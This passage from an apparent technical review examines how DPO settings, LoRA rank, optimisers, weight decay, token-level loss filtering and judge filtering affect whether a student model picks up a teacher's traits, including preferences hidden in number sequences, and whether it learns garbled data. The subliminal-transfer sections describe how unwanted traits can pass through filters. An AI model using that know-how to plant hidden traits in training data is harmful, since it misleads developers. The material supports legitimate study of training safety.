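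The other experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Its coefficient β sets the weight of a KL penalty for diverging from the model as it was before training. Feng and colleagues took existing preference data and selected the pairs whose preferred answer became relatively more likely when they told the model to love owls. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made the students write about owls more often, at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. At 0.02 or below, students either became incoherent or barely acquired the preference.

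At 0.64, some or all of the gain disappeared, although the students kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs. A developer who chose β by ranking accuracy would have picked a setting where the trait was weaker. KL penalties restrain a model's outputs rather than its weights, so they can affect a trait differently.

### More examples or more passes

Increasing the amount of data had a similar effect to lowering the rank. Feng and colleagues trained students on 10,000 different cat-lover sequences for three passes, 25,800 for two, and 500,000 for one. Students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats from 10,000 sequences, but students at every rank, and the fully fine-tuned student, acquired it strongly from 500,000. Full fine-tuning needed the most data, and it produced a preference for dogs only at one million examples.

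The larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the researchers trained students on the same 10,000 sequences for up to 40 passes. Students could reproduce their training sequences within a few passes and soon stopped improving on new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at the higher ranks it stayed below what two passes over 25,800 sequences had produced, even though 40 passes came to 400,000 sequences counting repeats, almost eight times as many. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the common signal outgrows the unrelated remainders only as distinct examples accumulate.

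Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple changes, and that a preference for cats is a simple change to the model. A student can learn the teacher's general tendency without storing something new for each sequence, as it would have to if it memorised them. Memorising more distinct examples requires storing more, and low-rank updates and weight penalties limit how much a student can store.

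Their analysis of the trained weights partly supports this. In students with low and moderate ranks, one or two directions per weight matrix carried nearly all of the preference. But a fully fine-tuned student that named the owl 86% of the time had an effective rank of 1,938, so the preference doesn't require a low-rank update. When the researchers kept only the eight strongest directions in each of its matrices, the rate fell to 19%. When they scaled those eight directions up to the size of the whole update, the rate returned to 86%, which shows that the preference was in the strongest directions and didn't need the many weak ones.

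That result suggests removing the weak directions after training, but the experiment did not test whether this removes corruption. When Feng and colleagues enlarged the strongest directions in students they had fully fine-tuned on the Catholicism data, the students stopped answering coherently.

None of this work used deliberately garbled data, and the filter discarded every completion that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. The experiments therefore show that a consistent trait can survive strong regularisation, and even depend on it, but they do not show that the student avoids learning corruption. The individual numbers in each sequence do resemble corruption in that they follow no pattern across examples, but a student that memorises them does not necessarily write garbled prose.

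The paper also treats the preference as an unwanted influence. If a sarcastic teacher also consistently insults the user, the same restraints could strengthen the insults. Mixing in clean answers worked better against an unwanted preference. When Feng and colleagues substituted clean answers for some of those from a teacher with a preference for Ronald Reagan, that preference weakened at every rank and under full fine-tuning.

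### The dispute over LoRA and optimisers

Earlier experiments had suggested that a very low rank prevents transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 sequences at many ranks and found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased. The base model named the cat 9.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% after training at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128. The best rank differed between animals, and a preference for eagles reached 71.9% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning transferred none of the preferences, so they concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA.

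Nief and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.0002, for every rank. LoRA adds (α/r)BA to each weight matrix, where r is now the rank and α is a constant the developer chooses. They set α equal to r, which fixes the multiplier at 1. Under Adam, each entry of B moves by about the learning rate in the first step, whatever the rank, and the contributions of the r columns add up. A rank-256 adapter can therefore change a layer's output about 256 times as much as a rank-1 adapter in that step, so the low-rank students may simply have learned too little.

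Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U at this learning rate. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the rising half of the curve disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. The falling half remained but flattened with 500,000 examples. Any claim about the best rank therefore depends on the learning rate and the amount of data.

Results also differ for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every parameter. Blank and colleagues found that students trained with SGD reached a similarly low loss to those trained with Adam but did not acquire the preference. When the researchers froze the few parameters with very large gradients and gave all the others the same scale, the preference transferred. However, Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. Morgulis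 and Hewitt also succeeded with SGD, on data from a steered teacher. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce one reported success with SGD when they tried its settings.

Feng and colleagues compared the optimisers at rank 8 over 4,500 steps. SGD transferred the preference with 100,000 different sequences but not with 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. AdamW transferred it even with the repeated data. SGD also needed a learning rate of 3, 15,000 times the rate for AdamW.

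| | Nief and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank | Middle ranks transfer best | Rank 8 in the main experiments | Lowest ranks transfer best; nearly flat with 500,000 examples |
| Full fine-tuning | No transfer | No transfer in three models | Transfers with enough data |
| Plain SGD | About as good as AdamW | No transfer | Transfers with 100,000 different examples |

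The results on larger datasets show that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary, but they don't explain how Nief and colleagues succeeded with SGD on only 10,000 examples.

Nief and colleagues also found that the cat preference depended on the system prompt, which tuning the learning rate doesn't address. Their students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. When a prompt called the rank-8 cat student ChatGPT instead, it named the cat only 1.0% of the time. Switching the adapter off at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt also removed most of the effect. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt as in training, so their results don't show whether a low-rank preference survives a change of prompt. A developer should therefore measure a trait under several system prompts. A visible trait such as sarcasm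 may depend less on the prompt, because it is directly connected to the answers in the training data.

Rank matters less for students of steered teachers. Feng and colleagues trained students on 10,000 sequences from such teachers and found that transfer was about the same from rank 1 to rank 256. Full fine-tuning transferred less for cats and owls but about as much for dogs. The experiment had only one run per setting, but it suggests that lowering the rank would do little to strengthen a trait from a steered teacher. Whether it would reduce the garbling is unknown.

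The same group's results also weaken the rule that a preference transfers only if steering can produce it. Preferences for rabbits and frogs transferred strongly at rank 1, with a higher learning rate than the preference for cats needed, although steering had failed to produce them in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

### Low rank when the labels are wrong

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show how limiting the update affects what a model learns from noise. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, fine-tuned BERT to grade the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale and, separately, to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types. They compared full fine-tuning with four methods that train only a small part of the model. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data when 60% of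 the training labels were wrong. "Peak" is the best accuracy at any point in training, and "end" is the average over the last few epochs.

| Method | Reviews, peak | Reviews, end | Bank questions, peak | Bank questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 47.9 | 35.5 | 78.2 | 58.5 |
| LoRA | 48.2 | 46.1 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| Trainable prompt vectors | 47.7 | 45.7 | 83.2 | 77.2 |
| Bias terms only | 48.1 | 43.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
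| Small added layers | 47.2 | 38.1 | 80.9 | 67.1 |

LoRA mainly helped by reducing the loss of accuracy when training went on too long. On reviews, full fine-tuning lost 12.4 points between its peak and the end of training, while LoRA lost 2.1. But their peaks were only 0.3 points apart, so stopping full fine-tuning at its peak would have given nearly the same result. On bank questions, LoRA's peak was 3.7 points higher than full fine-tuning's, which suggests that LoRA had a benefit there that early stopping would not have provided.

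LoRA's advantage was smaller when wrong labels followed a pattern. With 40% uneven noise on the bank questions, LoRA peaked at 64.5%, compared with 66.9% for full fine-tuning, although LoRA still did better at the end. As the theory would predict, a low-rank update fits errors more easily when they share a pattern.

Kim and colleagues also found that wrong labels interfered with learning the correct ones. With noisy data, the limited methods fitted the wrong labels less well, but they also fitted the correct labels less well than they had on clean data. In a trait dataset, garbled answers could therefore weaken the sarcasm a low-rank student learns, even if the student never memorises the garbling.

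*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) tries to explain the robustness by counting degrees of freedom. A rank-r update to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) of them. Steele proves that when there are more examples than degrees of freedom, the update cannot fit some sets of labels. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the threshold is 8,191 examples at rank 1 and 65,472 at rank 8.

Adapters are often well within this limit, because developers usually put them on many matrices. A rank-1 adapter on all the attention and feedforward matrices of Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million trainable parameters, or almost 100 for each of the 25,800 sequences in the cat experiment. The parameter count alone therefore can't explain why that student learned the preference so well. The theorem also shows only that an adapter can't fit some labellings, and it may still be able to fit the wrong labels in a real dataset.

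Steele also estimates how the best rank depends on noise. For squared loss, the expected error has three parts, up to constants:

r^(−2α) + rd/n + ηrd/n

Here η is the share of wrong labels, n is the number of examples, and α measures how easily a low-rank update can capture the correct pattern (it is unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant). The first term is the loss from using too low a rank. The other two terms are random error and fitted noise, and both grow with the rank r. The total is lowest when r is proportional to (n/(d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)).

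With α = 1, raising the noise from zero to 50% lowers the best rank by only 13%, while using ten times as much data more than doubles it. Under this formula, noise alone is little reason to choose a much lower rank. The formula is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that high ranks need more data.

Comparing a low-rank adapter with a high-rank one can help find wrong labels. Steele trains both on the same data and flags the examples that only the high-rank adapter fits. This gave an F1 score of 91.1% on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of wrong labels found. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) also uses two adapters, one to memorise clean examples and the other to memorise noisy ones.

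All of this evidence comes from classification or related theory. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* notes that earlier studies of noisy fine-tuning mostly used classification and a single type of noise. Those studies measured whether the correct class ranked first, so their results don't show whether a low-rank student would garble fewer of its sampled answers.

### Weight decay on corrupted arithmetic

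The clearest case of a weight penalty undoing memorised errors comes from a very small network. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, where the count restarts at 0 after 96, so 96 + 3 gives 2. They trained it on half of the 9,409 possible sums, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The next table shows the results at the end of training for different strengths of weight decay, with training accuracy measured against the corrupted answers.

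| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Between 65% and 100% | Near 100% |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Chance | Chance |

At a penalty strength of 15, the network reproduced none of the wrong answers in its training data and gave the true answers to those sums instead. At 20, it learned the rule, but then its weights shrank until it no longer worked. The useful range was narrow, though Doshi and colleagues link the collapse to the network's particular activation function and to adaptive optimisers.

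The network used different neurons to apply the rule and to memorise answers. The weights of the rule-applying neurons rose and fell in a regular wave across the numbers, while those of the memorising neurons were irregular. Removing the irregular neurons from a network trained without weight decay removed the memorised errors and kept accuracy on new sums high. Weight decay had much the same effect during training, because it turned memorising neurons into rule-applying ones.

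With weight decay, the network first fitted all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and learned the rule. It then dropped the wrong answers, and training accuracy fell to the share of answers that were correct. Early stopping relies on the opposite order, so it could have kept the errors here. A developer who uses a strong weight penalty should track the trait and the corruption for longer before choosing a checkpoint.

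The experiment provides limited evidence about how weight decay affects answers to new prompts. At this noise level, the network without weight decay was already almost perfect on new sums, so the penalty mainly changed its answers to sums it had trained on. In harder cases, the penalty let the network learn the rule from less data. Larger training sets also made the network ignore some wrong answers without any penalty. Doshi and colleagues found that stronger weight decay also favoured the rule in one-layer transformers and three-layer networks.

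A single rule determines every right answer in addition, but a student can't derive the date of an obscure battle from a rule. Weight decay could therefore remove a memorised false date without supplying the true one.

### When the rank is too low

A rank-1 update can be enough to transfer a preference for cats, but some traits need a higher rank. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a teacher answers in French only when the prompt contains a woman's name. Transfer was weaker at ranks 1 and 2, strongest at ranks 3 to 8, and fell from rank 32 upward. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the habit, although it matched the teacher's output probabilities on the training data equally well. When they repeated the letter-counting experiment, they found no clear difference between ranks 1 and 128, but full fine-tuning produced about half as much improvement as LoRA.

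The rank a trait needs may depend on how the teacher acquired it. The French-speaking teacher used a rank-8 adapter and was the only such teacher tested, so it is unclear whether the best student rank depends on the trait or on the teacher's adapter. The students were also still improving when training ended, so the lowest ranks might have caught up with more training.

Feng and colleagues separated these possibilities better in a small image experiment. They trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained students to match some of its other outputs on images of pure noise. The students learned to recognise digits without seeing any. With enough noise images, their accuracy rose with the rank of their updates up to about 16 and then levelled off. When the researchers limited the teacher's update to a chosen rank, the students stopped improving at about that rank. Learning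 to recognise ten digits seems to need more directions than learning to prefer a particular animal.

By analogy, sarcasm in every answer may need only a few directions, because the student makes a similar change everywhere. Sarcasm about politics but patience when the user is upset may need more. A developer who tested only for sarcasm in general might choose a rank too low for the student to learn the exceptions.

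To estimate how many directions a trait needs, the developer can train an adapter at a high rank, keep only its strongest directions and test the trait again. The number depends on the test. One direction preserved nearly all of the teacher's French answers, but preserving the full difference in probability between French and English took about three. The developer should therefore test the trait's strength and exceptions, as well as whether it appears at all. The developer should also retune the learning rate at each rank before rejecting that rank.

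## Filtering by loss and discounting surprising tokens

Weight penalties and low-rank updates limit how the student can change, but the student still trains on every token. Loss-based filtering drops or down-weights examples or tokens that a chosen model predicts badly. The choice of model matters because the base model can assign high loss to text that shows a new trait, as it does to garbled text.

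### Small-loss selection in image classification

The method grew out of the early-learning phenomenon. If a network fits correct labels before wrong ones, the mislabelled images should have the highest losses partway through training. Some early versions trained a network on the images where its own loss was low. But once the network has fitted a wrong label, its loss on that image falls, so the method selects the image again.

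To break this loop, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks with different random starting weights. For each batch of images:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image.
2. Each network selects the images with the lowest losses.
3. Each network trains on the images that the other one selected.

In epoch T, each network keeps a share R of the batch:

R = 1 − ε · min(T/10, 1)

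Here ε is the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. With half the labels wrong, the networks keep 96 of the 128 images in each batch after five epochs and 64 after ten. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over the last ten epochs. MentorNet is the earlier method in which a network selects its own images.

| Images and wrong labels | Standard training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
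|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% spread evenly | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% moved to one other class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% spread evenly | 25.2 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% moved to one other class | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

The method is sensitive to how much data it discards. On MNIST with half the labels wrong, discarding 50% of each batch gave 91.3% accuracy, 62.5% gave 98.6%, and 75% gave only 79.4%. A developer rarely knows the corruption rate of a new synthetic dataset well enough to choose the right fraction.

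*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) estimated the division from the losses. After a warm-up on all the data, it fitted two bell curves to the losses and computed each image's probability of belonging to the low-loss curve. If the probability was below a threshold, usually 0.5, it kept the image but replaced its label with the average prediction of two networks. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels randomised, accuracy at the end of training was 92.9%, compared with 26.1% for standard training.

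Patterned errors caused trouble here too. When the wrong labels depended on the class, the network fitted them during the warm-up and most losses fell close to zero, so the two curves could no longer separate good labels from bad. Li and colleagues had to penalise confident predictions during the warm-up to spread the losses out.

Both methods assume that correct examples have lower losses when the selection is made. In the CIFAR experiments, the networks started from random weights, so their losses reflected what they had learned from the training images. A base model's loss before fine-tuning reflects its earlier training instead, and developers usually add a trait because the base model seldom shows it.

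### Why the base model's loss can remove the trait

Suppose a developer measures the loss on four kinds of token in the sarcasm dataset, briefly trains a copy of the base model on other sarcastic answers, and measures the loss again. The figures are invented.

| Token | Base model's loss | Loss after brief training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sarcastic word | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
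| Garbled token | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| False date | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Removing every token on which the base model's loss exceeds 4 nats deletes both the sarcasm and the garbled token. Applying the same threshold after brief training deletes only the garbled token, because training on other sarcastic answers helps the model predict sarcasm but not a random string. The false date remains in both cases, because the model can assign a wrong year almost as much probability as the right one.

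Raising the first cutoff to 7 nats would also work with these figures, but real losses overlap. The base model's loss may be 9 nats on an unusual sarcastic word and only 5 on a stray common word.

Averaging the loss over a whole answer makes the base model's loss even less useful. A clean 100-token answer with 20 sarcastic words has a mean loss of 1.8 nats, while a plain answer with five garbled tokens has a mean of 1.4. A filter that drops the answers with the highest mean loss would drop the sarcastic one first. After brief training, the sarcastic answer's mean is 1.02 and the garbled answer's is 1.28, so the filter would drop the garbled one first.

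A token's loss also depends on the text before it. Once an answer has started sarcastically, the base model gives further sarcasm a higher probability, so a base-loss filter would mainly remove the words that start it. The student might then learn to continue a sarcastic answer without learning to begin one. Loss filters also miss loops, because after a phrase has appeared several times, the model predicts the next repetition almost perfectly. The repetitions even lower the answer's mean loss, so a developer needs a separate check for them.

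Some recent methods deliberately mask surprising tokens, which keeps them in the text as context but excludes them from the loss. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) masks tokens with high perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to limit how much fine-tuning harms other tasks. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) masks the positions where the model is most uncertain and those where its predictions have moved furthest from a reference model's. As a student learns sarcasm, its predictions may move furthest at the sarcastic words, and this mask would stop the training there. Both methods are designed to preserve existing abilities, so they could easily weaken a new trait.

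Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the opposite rule in *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets*. They drop tokens that the base model already predicts with a probability above 95%, on the grounds that these teach it nothing new. They also drop tokens that receive very little attention from the model or look irrelevant to the task. Accuracy improved over ordinary fine-tuning by up to 13.3% on mathematics and 13.7% on medicine. Their probability rule would keep both the sarcasm and the garbling, because both are new to the model and the rule doesn't account for which one the developer wants.

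### Scoring tokens by how much the loss falls

Comparing two models gives more information than one model's loss. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, define the reducible holdout loss of an example as

score = loss of the model in training − loss of a reference model trained on held-out data

An example the model has already learned has a low loss under both models, so its score is low. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both, because the held-out data doesn't help to predict its label, so its score is also low. The score is high only when the reference model predicts the example well and the model in training does not yet.

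At each step, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch and trained on the highest-scoring tenth. They compared this with training on all examples equally and with selecting the examples with the highest loss, a common way to speed up training by skipping those the model already predicts well. The table gives final test accuracy when 10% of the training labels were wrong.

| Images | All examples equally | Highest loss | Highest reducible loss |
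|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 78% | 16% | 82% |

Choosing high losses filled the batches with wrong labels. Subtracting the reference loss avoided this, even when the reference model was small and inaccurate.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same difference to single tokens during a language model's continued pretraining. They first tracked token losses during ordinary training on mathematical web pages. The loss stayed low for 51% of tokens, fell for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. In a trait dataset, the loss would probably fall on trait words and stay high on scattered garbling.

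They trained their reference model on half a billion tokens of selected mathematical text. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the 60% of tokens with the highest scores. It averaged 38.1% on nine tests, compared with 21.6% after training on every token. Mistral 7B averaged 66.2% when trained on the top 70% of tokens and 55.8% when trained on all of them.

Most of that gain seems to have come from the selected text rather than from removing noise. Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model on the web pages themselves instead of selected text, and chose tokens by its loss and uncertainty. This raised the average on six of the tests from 21.5% to 24.8%, while the reference model trained on selected text had raised it to 44.1%. A good reference model can steer training toward the material a developer wants, but these results provide little evidence about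 how well it removes garbling.

In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) extended the method to fine-tuning. They made the reference model by training a base model on 10,000 examples, scored each token by how much its loss dropped between the base model and the reference, and kept the 60% with the largest drops. In their "self-evolving" version, they split 50,000 examples into five parts and updated the reference after cleaning each part. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding.

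| Training tokens | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.2 | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| All | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Random 60% | 49.4 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| Top 60%, fixed reference | 52.0 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Top 60%, self-evolving reference | 53.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |

The random-selection control shows that training on fewer tokens did not by itself produce the gain. But Pang and colleagues started from examples that a language model had already rated highly, and most of the "noise" they removed was uninformative words. They did not measure a trait or add garbled text.

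Ranking tokens across the whole dataset meant that the share removed could range from almost none of a good answer to almost all of a bad one. Removing the same share from every answer, as in Rho-1, did slightly worse on all three models. For trait data, ranking across the dataset makes more sense because garbled text tends to be concentrated in certain answers.

A developer who only wants to remove garbling doesn't need to discard the words with small drops in loss. In the invented example, ordinary words have the smallest drop apart from the false date, but training on them helps the student stay readable. Masking only the tokens whose loss remains high under the reference model would be safer.

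Pang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error, where M is the number of tokens, η is the share of tokens wrongly included or excluded, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ η + √(2 log(4/δ)/M)

Under this bound, cleaning helps if it lowers η by more than the loss of data raises the other term. With ten million tokens, 60% of them kept and δ = 0.05, η has to fall by only 0.03 percentage points. But the bound weights every token equally. Suppose 2% of tokens are garbled and 1% carry the trait. If a filter removes both, η falls from 2% to 1%, which counts as an improvement under the bound even though the filter has deleted the whole trait.

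### What the reference model has to know

A difference score can separate the trait from garbling only if the reference model has learned the trait. Pang and colleagues replaced their 3B reference model with the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On TydiQA, a set of questions in several languages, the new reference scored 21.6, against 41.2 for the old one, and students trained on its selection scored 39.2 instead of 52.6. On MMLU, the new reference scored 11 points higher, but students scored about the same with either reference. By analogy, a large assistant that is never sarcastic would be a poor reference for the sarcasm dataset, because it would assign the sarcasm as low a probability as the base model does.

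The reference model must not have memorised the examples it scores. If it has trained on them until a garbled token's loss falls from 9 nats to 0.5, the drop of 8.5 is far above the 3.5 for sarcasm, so the filter selects the garbled token first. Mindermann and colleagues avoid this without extra data by splitting the training set in half, training a reference model on each half, and using each model to score the other half.

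With that precaution, the reference model can still be useful when its own training data contains scattered noise. For Clothing-1M, a collection of web images with many wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues trained the reference model on a tenth of the same noisy collection. It reached 62% accuracy, but the model trained with its scores reached 72%, compared with 70% for training on all examples equally. Yang and colleagues object that methods of this kind assume a noise-free reference dataset, which fine-tuning data rarely is. The clothing result suggests this objection is too strong when the noise is scattered.

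Corruption that follows a pattern can pass the filter. If the same stray token appears at a given point in a fifth of the answers, a reference model trained on other answers learns to give it a probability of 0.2. The token's loss then falls from 9 nats to 1.6, a larger drop than for the sarcasm. A habit of insulting the user would pass for the same reason, since the score measures only what a model can learn from consistent patterns in the data.

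Updating the reference can magnify its early strengths and weaknesses. Over four updates, the self-evolving reference's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.5 to 51.1, while its MMLU score fell from 57.3 to 56.2. Suppose a dataset is meant to teach sarcasm in general but patience with upset users. If the first reference had not learned this exception, the tokens in the patient replies would score badly and the filter would remove them from later rounds, so the final model might not learn the exception either.

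Training a reference model takes time. *ssToken* (2025) credits reference models with substantial gains but calls for more practical ways to select tokens. The base model, given a system prompt that asks for sarcasm, could serve as a reference without further training. The score would be the loss without the prompt minus the loss with it, the same difference that Blank and colleagues measured on the cat lovers' number lists. This reference has never trained on the corrupted answers, so it cannot have learned their faults. The idea would need testing on garbled data, and it can work only for traits that a prompt produces.

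### Losses that discount improbable tokens

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision about each token, whereas a weighted loss can discount it gradually. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) writes many fine-tuning losses in one form:

loss = −Σ wₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the model's probability for the training token at position t. Ordinary fine-tuning sets every weight wₜ to 1. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, as *PriFT* (2026) defines it, sets wₜ to the current value of pₜ and treats that weight as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the same gradient as the loss 1 − p, because

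∇(1 − p) = −∇p = p · ∇(−log p)

The gradient for each token is therefore p times its cross-entropy gradient. A trait token with p = 0.001 gets a thousandth of its usual gradient. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the raw scores of the four invented tokens at the start of training.

| Token | Probability | Push from cross-entropy | Push from 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
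| False date | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Sarcastic word | 0.0067 | 0.99 | 0.0067 |
| Garbled token | 0.00012 | 1.00 | 0.00012 |

Under the loss 1 − p, the sarcastic word has 54 times as strong an effect on training as the garbled token, so the loss gives more weight to the trait than to garbling. But the false date has about 17 times as strong an effect as the sarcastic word, whose effect is so weak that a short training run may barely change the model's sarcasm.

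Learning can start much more slowly with the loss 1 − p than with cross-entropy. Suppose the target in every example is the same trait token, and let z be its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Cross-entropy raises z at a rate proportional to 1 − p, while the loss 1 − p raises it at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). Going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 takes 7.9 units of time with cross-entropy and 1,013 with 1 − p, or 128 times as long. A higher learning rate can make up some of the difference, but it also speeds up the learning of false dates.

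The loss has an attractive property once training has run its course. Let qᵢ be the share of training examples with token i at some position. The average loss is then

Σ qᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ qᵢpᵢ

The loss 1 − p is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the most common token. If 90% of examples have the right word and the rest have scattered stray tokens, a student trained to this minimum never produces the stray tokens, even at temperature 1. A student that minimises cross-entropy still produces them 10% of the time. Training on 1 − p therefore builds the effect of greedy decoding into the weights, which early stopping and weight penalties do not do.

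Using 1 − p as the loss can help a developer choose a checkpoint for the same reason. In the earlier example with noisy validation data, checkpoint A produced stray tokens 0.1% of the time and B 10% of the time, but B had the lower cross-entropy. The average of 1 − p is lower for A (0.101) than for B (0.190), so a developer using this loss would choose A.

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that Dynamic Fine-Tuning eventually puts all the probability on the most common token in the data. In the paper's comparison, Dynamic Fine-Tuning quickly concentrated nearly all the probability on the top-ranked token, while ordinary fine-tuning left it fairly spread out.

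For open-ended text, this sharpening has the drawbacks of greedy decoding. It can favour a stray token that is more common than any single good continuation, or replace a sarcastic word with a more common plain one. It would also remove variety from clean data.

Several variants try to soften these effects:

- Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting keeps the weights of improbable tokens from vanishing.
- Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning adds a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model.
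- Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning gives more weight to positions where the model is uncertain.
- Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning strengthens the tokens that a separate prior supports, while leaving some probability for the alternatives.

Weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty might help separate a trait such as sarcasm from noise. The model's predictions are uncertain at the start of an answer, so a sarcastic opening would keep its weight. A stray token in the middle of a familiar name would get little weight, because the model's prediction there is almost certain. The method would be less useful against garbling that begins between sentences, where predictions are also uncertain.

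A developer could also begin with cross-entropy and switch to 1 − p once the student starts to show the trait. After the brief training in the example, the sarcastic word has a probability of 0.22 and the garbled token 0.0002. The loss 1 − p would then push the sarcasm hard enough to matter, and about 850 times as hard as the garbling. It would still push the false date about two thirds as hard as the sarcasm.

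### Checking answers against the model's own

Wrong but fluent answers call for a test of content. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, compare each training answer with what the base model would answer itself. The method has four steps:

1. The base model answers each question directly, and again after several rounds of reasoning and reflection.
2. A checker keeps the training answer if it agrees with these two answers.
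3. For the other questions, the model writes new answers with similar, trusted examples in its prompt, and a reviewer combines them with the answers from step 1.
4. The method keeps the half of the new answers in which the model was most confident.

Luo and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the training answers in five question-answering datasets and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for two epochs. In a simpler baseline, "self-selection", the model itself selects the good data.

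| Dataset and method | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| MMLU, self-selection | 59.1 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| MMLU, RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| PubMedQA, ordinary fine-tuning | 66.4 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| PubMedQA, self-selection | 57.8 | 46.0 | 22.6 |
| PubMedQA, RobustFT | 75.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 |

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 65.3 on MMLU and 72.0 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, so RobustFT prevented the damage and added about three points. Luo and colleagues conclude from the self-selection results that language models cannot identify noise well on their own. But the results are mixed, since self-selection beat ordinary fine-tuning in nine of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level and lost in five.

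The agreement check and the confidence filter contributed most to performance. At 30% noise, removing the check lowered the MMLU score from 68.2 to 65.3, and removing the filter lowered it to 65.7. Removing the reviewer lowered it by only 0.2 points.

The agreement check that helps the method on factual questions would hurt it when the intended change is a trait such as sarcasm. The base model seldom answers sarcastically, so a checker that compared wording or tone would flag nearly every sarcastic answer, and the method would replace many of them with plain ones. A developer could check only the facts, such as whether a sarcastic answer gives the same date as the base model's own answers. But this would also flag correct dates that the base model doesn't know.

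*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that favouring familiar data can weaken a wanted change. To measure familiarity, the researchers had the base model write several responses to each instruction, then checked how consistent the responses were and how many meant the same as the training answer. In early experiments, choosing data by familiarity alone greatly reduced made-up facts, but it also made the model worse at following instructions, the skill the training was meant to improve.

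They therefore added a quality score from a model trained on 3,751 expert-labelled examples, and ordered the data by the average of each example's ranks on the two scores. Training on the top-ranked 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,002 synthetic examples, gave 50.3 on a measure of factual accuracy in biographies, while training on the whole set gave 42.4.

### Filtering with a judge

A judge model that scores the trait and coherence separately addresses the main weakness of loss filters, because it can classify a surprising but readable answer as sarcasm. It can also reject a repetitive answer with low loss.

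The trait and coherence scores need separate cut-offs. If the developer averages them, a sarcastic but garbled answer that scores 95 for the trait and 45 for coherence ranks level with one that scores 70 on both. The average rank that Si and colleagues use also lets a good result on one measure offset a bad one on another. Requiring at least, say, 60 for the trait and 75 for coherence removes the garbled answer, however sarcastic it is.

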